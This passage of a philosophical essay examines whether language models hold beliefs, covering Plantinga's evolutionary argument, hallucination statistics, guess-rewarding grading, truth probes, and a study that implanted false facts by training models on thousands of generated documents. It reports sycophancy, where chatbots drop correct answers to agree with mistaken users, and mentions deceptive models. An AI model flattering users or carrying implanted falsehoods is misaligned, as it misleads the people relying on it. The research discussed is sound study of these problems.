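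These are good reasons to say that capable models act as if they had a degree of belief, at least in decisions of this kind. That may be enough for an interpretationist. But a hospital's risk calculator that worked out one number per patient and applied each threshold to it would do even better than the language models, and only someone who, like Dennett, attributes beliefs to thermostats would say that it believed anything. The language models are more impressive because they apply one estimate across very different subjects and requests that nobody programmed them to connect.

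High scores do not show that the beliefs are true, because Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the model's answers and never from the patient's actual condition. If a model greatly overestimates the risk for everyone over sixty, and reports, screens and bets accordingly, one number will predict its answers very well even though they are wrong. In a separate check, Smolin and Wilder used the true outcomes to look for information about the outcome that was present in a model's decisions but missing from z. They found little in capable models. This suggests that z summarises whatever the model uses to decide, however good or bad that is.

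### Which thing has the belief

Suppose two people ask the same language model who the mayor is. One pastes in a newspaper report that Brandt won in June and gets the answer "Brandt". The other pastes in nothing and gets "Alvarez". If the believer is the model, meaning the trained weights, it seems to believe both answers. It is simpler to say there are two believers, each a running instance made up of the weights and the text of one conversation. But if the first user asks for a reply in the voice of an Alvarez supporter who refuses to accept the result, the same instance will print "Alvarez". So perhaps the believer is a persona, the model while it plays a particular character.

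Chalmers (2025), Goldstein and Lederman (2025), and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) have discussed candidates like these. Beckmann and Butlin connect the question with persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits. If such a direction reliably changed what a network asserted and how it made decisions, that would be a reason to treat the persona as more than a way of describing the network's behaviour.

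For an interpretationist, the believer is whichever candidate lets us predict most, and more than one may be useful. Smolin and Wilder tested two candidates, the model as a whole and a single instance of it, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each subject, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning that did not have to end in a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each piece. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones. The piece of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. Answers from a different instance predicted an instance's answers with some success, but answers from the same instance usually predicted them better.

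So part of what we would call belief seems to belong to the weights, and part arises as an instance reasons. Smolin and Wilder did not vary the persona, so they did not test whether belief belongs to it. Which of these we treat as the believer affects whether a belief tracks the truth, because the instance with the newspaper report has evidence about the June vote that the weights alone lack.

### Believing and being right

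Davidson didn't think that being easy to predict was enough for belief. He argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding the difference between believing something and being right about it. His evidence was surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I notice that things are not as I took them to be. Davidson thought that only a creature that uses language to communicate with others could understand this difference. It follows that a dog barking up the wrong tree has no false belief about where the cat went, and many philosophers take this as a reason to reject his requirement. A language model does at least use language, so it may meet his requirement.

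Cappelen and Dever think such a system would easily have the concept of truth. On the deflationary theory of truth, which they describe as perhaps the dominant one, there is little more to having the concept than seeing that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. ChatGPT also answers correctly when asked whether it is true or false that Bergen is in Norway. But that question is about Norway, and a system could answer it without ever distinguishing what someone believes from what is so.

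Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested this separation in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025). If a user says she believes something and asks whether she believes it, the right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 98.2 per cent of such questions correctly when the belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. The models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person, so they had some ability to separate belief from fact but often failed to use it when the user was wrong. One possible reason is that their training had rewarded them for correcting users. These models are now old, and newer ones may not fail in this way.

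A more recent study, *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), uses a puzzle that the British philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people don't always believe it is raining when it is. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because people who assert that it is raining present themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* tested 12 language models with sentences of this type about 200 ordinary facts, such as whether a side gate is closed, and asked whether it would make sense for a speaker called Robin to say them. Almost all the models ranked these sentences as people do, below normal ones and above outright contradictions such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

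The models distinguished asserting something from merely saying it, and had not simply memorised a form of words. Changing the wording did not generally make them more likely to accept the sentences, but changing the situation did. If Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the sentence made sense, and the models' acceptance rate rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For normal sentences, it rose by only 6 and 15 points.

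Zheng and colleagues then looked for the source of these judgements. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and whether she was making an assertion. They asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in each situation and, separately, which situation she was likely to be in if she said a given sentence. Someone who understands Moore's sentence by thinking about the speaker should give matching answers, but the models often did not. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Many models ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it is", and expected her to say that it was not safe. Yet when they were given the sentence first, they treated this situation as a likely explanation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering.

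When Robin made the assertion without any context, the models rejected the sentence in about 70 per cent of their written reasoning texts by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that people believe what they assert. In the study's texts, the models never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers, though they caution that written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer.

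Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted a sentence as one Robin would not say if its estimated probability fell below a cutoff of between 4 and 15 per cent, depending on the model. But if Robin would rarely say something in one situation and never in any other, a listener who hears it should infer that she is in that situation. The researchers also don't report how people do on the same pair of questions, so it is hard to tell how far the models fall short of ordinary understanding.

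Both studies concern what someone else believes, whereas Davidson's example was about finding oneself mistaken. Cappelen and Dever mention that when ChatGPT credits a book to the wrong philosopher and a user names the right one, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. Chatbots sometimes do the same when they were right and the user is wrong. To meet Davidson's requirement, a model would have to accept a correction only when it was right, and do so because it had checked the correction against the evidence.

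## Whether training for successful output produces true beliefs

A chatbot that gives up a correct answer because a user objects may be doing what its training rewarded. Engineers adjust a network's weights according to the text it produces, without checking for beliefs behind the text. Natural selection is similar, since an animal leaves more offspring because of what it does, whatever it may be thinking. If animals or machines have beliefs, we need a reason to expect such a process to make most of those beliefs true.

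### Plantinga's argument from evolution

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks there is no reason to expect evolution to produce true beliefs unless God guides it. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he defines naturalism as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He argues that nobody who understands his argument can rationally accept both naturalism and evolutionary theory. He quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that the main job of a nervous system is to get the body parts where they should be, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost."

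Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures much like us on another planet, who evolved without any guidance. Their beliefs could be related to their behaviour in four ways:

1. Their beliefs do not cause their behaviour.
2. Their beliefs cause behaviour, but only through their physical properties, and their content makes no difference.
3. The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour and makes them less likely to survive.
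4. The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour and helps them to survive.

If the content of beliefs makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones. Plantinga thinks this is the most likely situation if beliefs are structures in the brain, because the electrical properties of neurons, rather than the content of beliefs, move muscles. The same point troubled Reppert. Plantinga sets aside the possibility that content is harmful, which he considers very improbable.

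Plantinga argues that false beliefs can be useful even if the content of beliefs affects behavior, because actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. Suppose Paul, a prehistoric hominid, runs away from a tiger. He might believe it will eat him and want to live. But he would also run if he thought the tiger was a friendly cat, wanted to pet it, and believed that running away was the best way to do so. His errors could also be systematic. If he thinks that all plants and animals are witches, he may believe "that witch is dangerous" and "that witch is good to eat", which are false but guide him as well as the true versions would.

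Plantinga combines these cases in a weighted average. Let R be the claim that the creatures' faculties are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of their beliefs are true, and let C be the claim that content affects behaviour in a helpful way. Then, given naturalism and evolution:

P(R) = P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)

He suggests that the probability of R is 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that the probability of C is 0.3. The overall probability of R is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. He admits that these numbers are rough guesses, and says his argument works just as well if we can't estimate them at all.

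The result depends heavily on the probability that a belief's content has no effect on behavior. In a note, Plantinga considers someone who thinks content is as likely to affect behavior as not, and gets 0.55. He says this makes no significant difference, but he had described a low probability as one below 0.5. For someone who is sure that content affects behavior, the same formula gives 0.9.

### A thousand beliefs

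A materialist can object that a belief's content must affect behaviour if having that content just is having certain physical properties. Plantinga replies that those properties would cause the same useful behaviour whether the content was true or false. He therefore gives each belief a probability of about 0.5 of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, and reliable faculties require at least three quarters of them to be true, the probability that its faculties are reliable is below 10⁻⁵⁸. Plantinga credits the mathematician Paul Zwier with the calculation.

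The arithmetic is correct. The number of true beliefs would behave like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. We would expect about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16, so 750 is almost 16 standard deviations above that. An exact binomial calculation gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ for 750 or more heads. For a single faculty that produces only 100 beliefs, Plantinga gives a probability of no more than one in a million.

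But a creature's beliefs are not independent of one another. A contributor to a blog discussion, *plantinga on evolution vs naturalism* (2008), points out that animals inherit systems for forming beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. The truth of thousands of beliefs can therefore depend on one pair of eyes. Suppose a creature has ten such systems, each responsible for 100 beliefs and each with an even chance of being right about everything or wrong about everything. For at least three-quarters of the creature's beliefs to be true, at least eight of the ten systems must be right. The probability of that is 56/1,024, or about 5 per cent, which is low but far higher than 10⁻⁵⁸. Plantinga's own example of widespread error also conflicts with independence, because Paul's beliefs about witches are all false for the same reason.

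The figure of 0.5 matters even more. If each of the 1,000 beliefs had a probability of 0.8 of being true, and they were still independent, the chance that at least 750 were true would be above 99.9 per cent. So the tiny number adds almost nothing to the argument, because it mostly reflects the assumption that useful beliefs are no more likely to be true than false.

Theories that ground content in function give a reason to reject the assumption that content attaches to brain states at random. Millikan's theory, for instance, builds a connection between truth and usefulness into its account of content. This doesn't guarantee that most beliefs are true, just as most of the tail slaps a beaver uses to signal danger may be false alarms.

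Davidson held that even an omniscient interpreter would have to find most of a creature's beliefs true, which would also block the argument. Plantinga replies that to conclude the beliefs are true, Davidson seems to need the premise that anything an omniscient being would believe is true. But an omniscient being would believe that there is an omniscient being, so the premise implies that one exists.

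### What selection has to choose from

In the best-known reply, *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism* (1998), the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober object that Plantinga compares true beliefs with every false alternative he can imagine, whereas selection can act only on variants that actually occur. Zebras would escape lions more easily if they had machine guns, but no ancestral zebra had one. Plantinga offers no evidence that creatures like Paul existed and could pass on their way of thinking, which he would need to show that false but useful beliefs were as likely to evolve as true ones.

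Fitelson and Sober also think Plantinga misuses Churchland's remark. If two sets of beliefs produce equally good behaviour, selection won't favour the true set. It doesn't follow that truth is irrelevant to what evolves, because true beliefs may be more likely to produce good behaviour. Similarly, they argue, a low barometer reading is a good sign of rain, even though it adds nothing to the forecast once we know that a storm is approaching.

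Even beliefs that don't cause behaviour might be mostly true. In some human populations, anaemia and resistance to malaria occur together because the same gene produces both, although neither causes the other. Similarly, if one brain process produced both a true belief and a useful action, selection for the action would also spread the tendency to form the belief. Fitelson and Sober conclude that Plantinga is justified in considering such beliefs unlikely to be mostly true only if belief and action have no causal connection, not even a common cause.

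Their most useful suggestion is to ask how reliable our faculties are on particular subjects rather than in general. People are good at judging whether a stone is within reach and much worse at some kinds of reasoning about probability. Evolution would lead us to expect more reliable beliefs about matters that affected survival than about philosophy or theoretical science. But a rule that evolved for practical purposes may also work elsewhere, and they remark that modus ponens may be as useful in quantum physics as in avoiding tigers.

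### Likely text and true text

Critics of language models make a claim much like Churchland's. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and called it a stochastic parrot. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a basic language model has no notion of truth because it only predicts sequences. He allowed that it contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but nobody literally thinks that an encyclopedia knows the facts in it.

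In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had defined as speech made without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and his colleagues thought "bullshit" described a chatbot's false statements better than "lies" or "hallucinations", the usual word for plausible falsehoods that a model states as facts. In their view, engineers design ChatGPT to produce text that looks like human writing, so it produces even true statements without concern for truth.

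In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that tracking the truth can be a means to some other end. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about which companies will do well, and a traveller who only wants to get from Prague to Toronto needs accurate beliefs about flights. Likewise, pretraining rewards a network only for its predictions, but the network may still make those predictions by tracking the truth.

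Grzankowski and colleagues criticise the mistake of confusing the objective engineers use to train a system with what the trained system does. The objective is a rule for adjusting weights, and many different mechanisms can score well on it. They give the example of predicting what follows "2 + 2 =", which a network could get right either by doing the sum or by remembering the line.

This answers the argument that language models can't track the truth because of how engineers train them, but it doesn't show that they do. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some situations create little pressure to form accurate beliefs, or even pressure against forming beliefs at all, and they treat the question as largely empirical. They also report in the same paper that existing methods of finding truth inside a network failed on simple new sentences.

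The charge that language models bullshit may still be fair, but only for some questions. A network may contain accurate information about a subject and still produce a falsehood when the prompt makes one likely. Indifference to truth, in this sense, depends on how the system uses what it represents. Frankfurt's idea also applies most naturally to someone who could have cared about the truth and didn't. If a language model has no more concerns than a calculator does, saying that it doesn't care about truth is uninformative.

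### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Evolution can leave Paul with false beliefs about tigers because it tests only whether he runs from them, and with a suitable desire, almost any false belief can still make him run. Pretraining tests a language model on sentences. If a passage says that tigers eat people, a model that expects it to say that tigers like to be petted gets a worse score, whatever the model desires. So pretraining puts pressure on statements, which can be true or false, much more directly than evolution does, though a model could still print true sentences without believing them.

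In another respect, the language model is worse off than Paul. Paul's tiger was real, and misjudging it could kill him, but pretraining compares a model's predictions only with what people wrote. When most writers repeat a misconception, a model scores better by predicting the misconception than by predicting the truth. Pretraining therefore favours true beliefs only to the extent that the text is accurate, or that knowing the facts helps to predict people's mistakes.

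The comparison also fails at the last step of Plantinga's argument. He holds that anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution has a reason to doubt their own faculties, and therefore to doubt every belief they produce, including naturalism. He compares this to buying a thermometer and learning that the factory's owner deliberately makes some instruments unreliable. He argues that a scientific check on our faculties wouldn't help, because we would have to use those same faculties to read the results. Fitelson and Sober answer that doubting whether most of our beliefs are true is much weaker than doubting all of them, and that theists can't refute such a general doubt without circularity either.

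People can test a machine without this circularity, by comparing the thermometer with another one, or a language model's answers with election records. If someone argues that a model is probably unreliable because of how it was trained, that is a reason to test it, and the results then matter more than the argument.

### Why pretrained models state falsehoods

Some errors follow from the statistics of pretraining, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing the task of producing statements with the task of classifying them as valid or as errors. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that would be bad at classifying must also produce errors.

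Their proof turns any language model into a classifier. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible but false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of false ones chosen at random. Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

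The error rate is the probability that the model produces a false statement. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the training text.

The classifier can fail by accepting a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above the cutoff. It can also fail by rejecting valid statements. If δ is small, the model must produce statements from below the cutoff about as often as the training text contains them. When false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, the valid statements below the cutoff are too few to account for all of this output, so the rest must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

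A person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years. Suppose a model has to name a date for someone whose birthday it has no information about, and gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the valid one, which makes its misclassification rate one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

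Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such gaps are. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. They base this on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many places, but another person's may appear only in a single obituary.

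Kalai tried this with his own birthday. He asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Answers that vary like this don't depend on the fact, so a correct one would have been a lucky guess.

A model can also make errors when it has the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. The error came from how the model handled its input, which is split into tokens that may contain several letters. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and counted correctly.

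"Valid" does not always mean "true" in these results. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, and a false one that appears there counts as a fact. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by assuming that the training text is free of error. Real training text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to make models err more often.

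### Exams that reward guessing

A finished system need not make these errors. For example, a program that looked up answers in a reliable list and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that no model can answer every question correctly, because some have no available answer, but that a model can abstain when uncertain.

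Kalai and colleagues think that models seldom abstain because the usual tests discourage it. They examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which doesn't fit its own formula.) If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

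p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining. Its expected score from answering is above zero only if its probability of being correct is greater than 0.75. A model that is 90 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.6 and should answer, while one that is 60 per cent sure has an expected score of -0.6 and should abstain.

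Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 30, and the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. Under ordinary marking, the guesser wins by 76 to 70. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser's 24 errors reduce its score to 76 − 72 = 4, while the model that abstained still scores 70.

This rule rewards a model for accurately estimating how likely it is to be right, which is usually called calibration. If a calibrated model gives many answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them are correct. OpenAI's 2023 charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that adjusts a model according to rewards. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames post-training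 that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), a version of the research published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports that even state-of-the-art models, which are newer than the ones in these examples, still produce confident falsehoods. The paper's explanation is plausible, but its argument about marking shows only which behaviour would score best, not how much of the problem would disappear if everyone changed the marking.

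### Approval and checkable answers

Much post-training rewards answers that people like, and these can be false. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that several leading chatbots tended to agree with users' mistaken views, which is known as sycophancy. In the human ratings used for such training, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Raters, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a mistake over a correct one. Such training therefore favours agreement with the user, which leads to true answers only when the user is right.

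Engineers can avoid rewarding flattery by having a program check the answers. The program may compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, run software against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof. States that help a network get the reward are then more likely to carry information about the problem than about what somebody hopes to hear.

A checker can still reward the wrong thing. A test of an addition program can include only finitely many sums, so a program that computes a function like quus, which matches addition on the tested sums but differs on others, will pass. So will a program that only looks up stored answers to the tested sums. And if the checker gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including abstaining, guessing remains the best policy.

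Mehul Damani and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to guess in 2025. They had a model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. As well as rewarding correct answers, they subtracted (1 − q)² if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its real chance of being right. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while adding this penalty improved it without making answers less accurate. The method needs questions whose answers someone can mark as right or wrong. These are plentiful in mathematics and programming and much scarcer in history or politics.

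## Whether language models contain internal states that track truth

Accurate information can help a network do what it is trained to do, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has that information. A chatbot may say something false because the user seems to want it or because the chatbot is playing a character. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for a state that distinguishes true statements from false ones, regardless of the network's output.

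Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. A language model can't receive money, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about it. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degrees of belief from its decisions, but Herrmann and Levinstein are sceptical that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. They prefer to study the network's internals, because researchers can read and change any number in a network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

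### Four tests

Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model's activations, and a probe that turns it into a score for each statement. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether the pattern is belief-like, each of which it can pass to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: the scores are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
2. Coherence: the scores fit together. A statement and its negation get opposite scores, rewordings get the same score, and the method also works on compound sentences.
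3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the pattern works on every subject, from cities to numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on the pattern, as a believer relies on beliefs, to decide what to print.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds. But researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, not on claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct," and the true answer to a settled question is usually also the one in the textbooks. A system may also contain accurate information that has no effect on what it does. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can forecast prices well by reversing his advice, but he doesn't believe those forecasts and goes on buying the wrong shares.

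Researchers can test whether a probe assigns coherent probabilities without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, coherent beliefs can all be false. A probe would pass this test perfectly if it tracked what is true in a possible world where every election had a different winner.

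The uniformity test rules out a pattern that works only for sentences about cities, but not one that marks whether a sentence contains the word "not", since a probe could read that pattern in the same way on any subject. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the test as partly practical. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use one probe to find them all.

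Researchers can test whether a model uses the pattern by intervening on it, as they did with Othello-GPT. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence that the state guided its choice. But many states influence output without being beliefs, such as one that makes the model agree with whatever a user says. It is also hard to predict what a belief should make a model output, because a deceptive model would rely on true beliefs as much as an honest one.

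### The first truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on OPT, a language model from Facebook with 6.7 billion weights. They used 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the probes usually did fairly well.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and layer. However, hardly any of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probe at one layer classified 82.1 per cent of scientific facts correctly but only 37.3 per cent of their negations. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific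 facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 56.8 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify the negation of every statement it classified correctly, so it would score about 18 per cent on negated statements. The actual score lies between that and the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the probe responded partly to the affirmative statement inside the negated one.

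Image classifiers make similar mistakes. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that the truth probes could have learned to detect instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. Adding negated sentences to the training data rules out only the first. Researchers can't rule out every such property, because they can only label sentences whose truth is already established.

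Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels in 2022. They gave a network pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trained a probe p to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by giving everything a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises a probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme scores however uncertain the model is. At best, the probe can show which statements a model takes to be true, but not how confident it is.

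Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, and were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that the models sometimes gave false answers even though they contained the right information. But on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as the GPT series, accuracy was 62.1 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes satisfied the consistency condition almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers use whichever labelling is more accurate, which makes 50 per cent the lowest possible result. The probes had learned to detect negation. At one layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012.

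A better way of disguising the negations might have prevented this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a general objection. For any claim A, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to one. If A is the claim that a statement is both true and believed by most people, a probe could give the statement the probability of A and its negation the probability of not-A. The probe would then satisfy the condition exactly without isolating truth.

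### A direction for truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler probe in work they first released in 2023. They treated a network's activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They averaged the points for true and false statements separately, then drew an arrow from the false average to the true average. Each statement's score was how far along the arrow its point lay. In large enough models, true and false statements separated clearly along such arrows.

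They also tested whether the models used this information. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and found that shifting its activations along the arrow changed how likely it was to answer "True" or "False". This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it concerns only the model's verdicts on truth. An effect on what the model recommends or does would be more convincing, because a state could control the choice between two words without guiding anything else.

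Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction sometimes differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this weak evidence against uniformity and coherence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report a later explanation from Bürger and colleagues, who propose that language models have a general direction for truth and another whose meaning depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

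Some simple algebra shows how this could produce results worse than chance. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Call the general direction g and the other one h, and suppose they are at right angles. An affirmative statement moves the activations by t(g + h), and a negated one by t(g − h). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will read along g + h. Its score for a negated statement is then:

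t(g − h) · (g + h) = t(|g|² − |h|²)

If h is longer than g, the score has the wrong sign, so the probe will label true negations as false and false ones as true. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can find g and avoid this error.

Researchers have also asked why a network would develop a direction for truth when nobody labels the sentences in its training text as true or false. One hypothesis is that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. An article that says the moon landings were faked is more likely than an encyclopaedia to go on to say that the earth is flat, so a network that represents the first claim as false can better predict the next one. But a network could make the same prediction by recognising the style of a conspiracy theorist, so the direction may track a kind of writer instead of truth.

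In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as a minimal functionalism that defines a belief as a state with a certain basic causal role.

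These results are much more encouraging than those from 2023. Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people aren't fully coherent either, but we would also expect it if the probes were detecting a mixture of truth and something that usually accompanies it. The result on uniformity is weaker than it may sound, because training a probe on varied data helps it find whatever the topics have in common, which may be more than truth.

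### Teaching a model something false

If a probe reads what a model takes to be true, changing what the model takes to be true should change the reading, even when the facts stay the same. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by trying to make models believe falsehoods. Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some falsehoods were plausible, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

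The researchers compared three methods. In the first, they stated the falsehood in the model's prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. In the second, they edited the weights that seemed to store the fact. In the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that took the falsehood for granted, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

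To see how far the falsehood had spread, they gave the model tasks that relied on it only indirectly. For the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to talk the model out of the claim.

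Models that had only read the falsehood in a prompt used it in these tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Editing weights usually failed to produce anything coherent. Training on documents worked best by far. Models trained this way applied most of the falsehoods, defended them, and sometimes tried to convince Claude that it was mistaken. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, implanted falsehoods also held up when the model reasoned for longer before answering. The probe results were consistent with the behaviour. After training on documents, the model's activations for plausible falsehoods resembled those for true statements, but its activations for claims that contradicted basic knowledge could still be told apart from them. When the falsehood was only in the prompt, the activations for it still differed from those for genuine knowledge.

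*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a model on 200 to 500 documents per false fact, with the fact stated in the prompt before each document. This worked better than only prompting the original model, but the trained model still gave up the false facts when someone challenged it over several turns.

Implanted falsehoods show that the state a probe detects can be wrong, as must be possible for any belief-like state. They also show how a belief can fail to track the truth. The documents would have given 450°F whatever temperature cakes really need, so the model's belief about cakes, if it is one, fails Nozick's third condition. A student taught from doctored textbooks would be in the same position. But the experiments can't show that the probes detect belief rather than consensus, because the 40,000 documents also make the falsehood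 something that many texts assert.

### Playing Darwin

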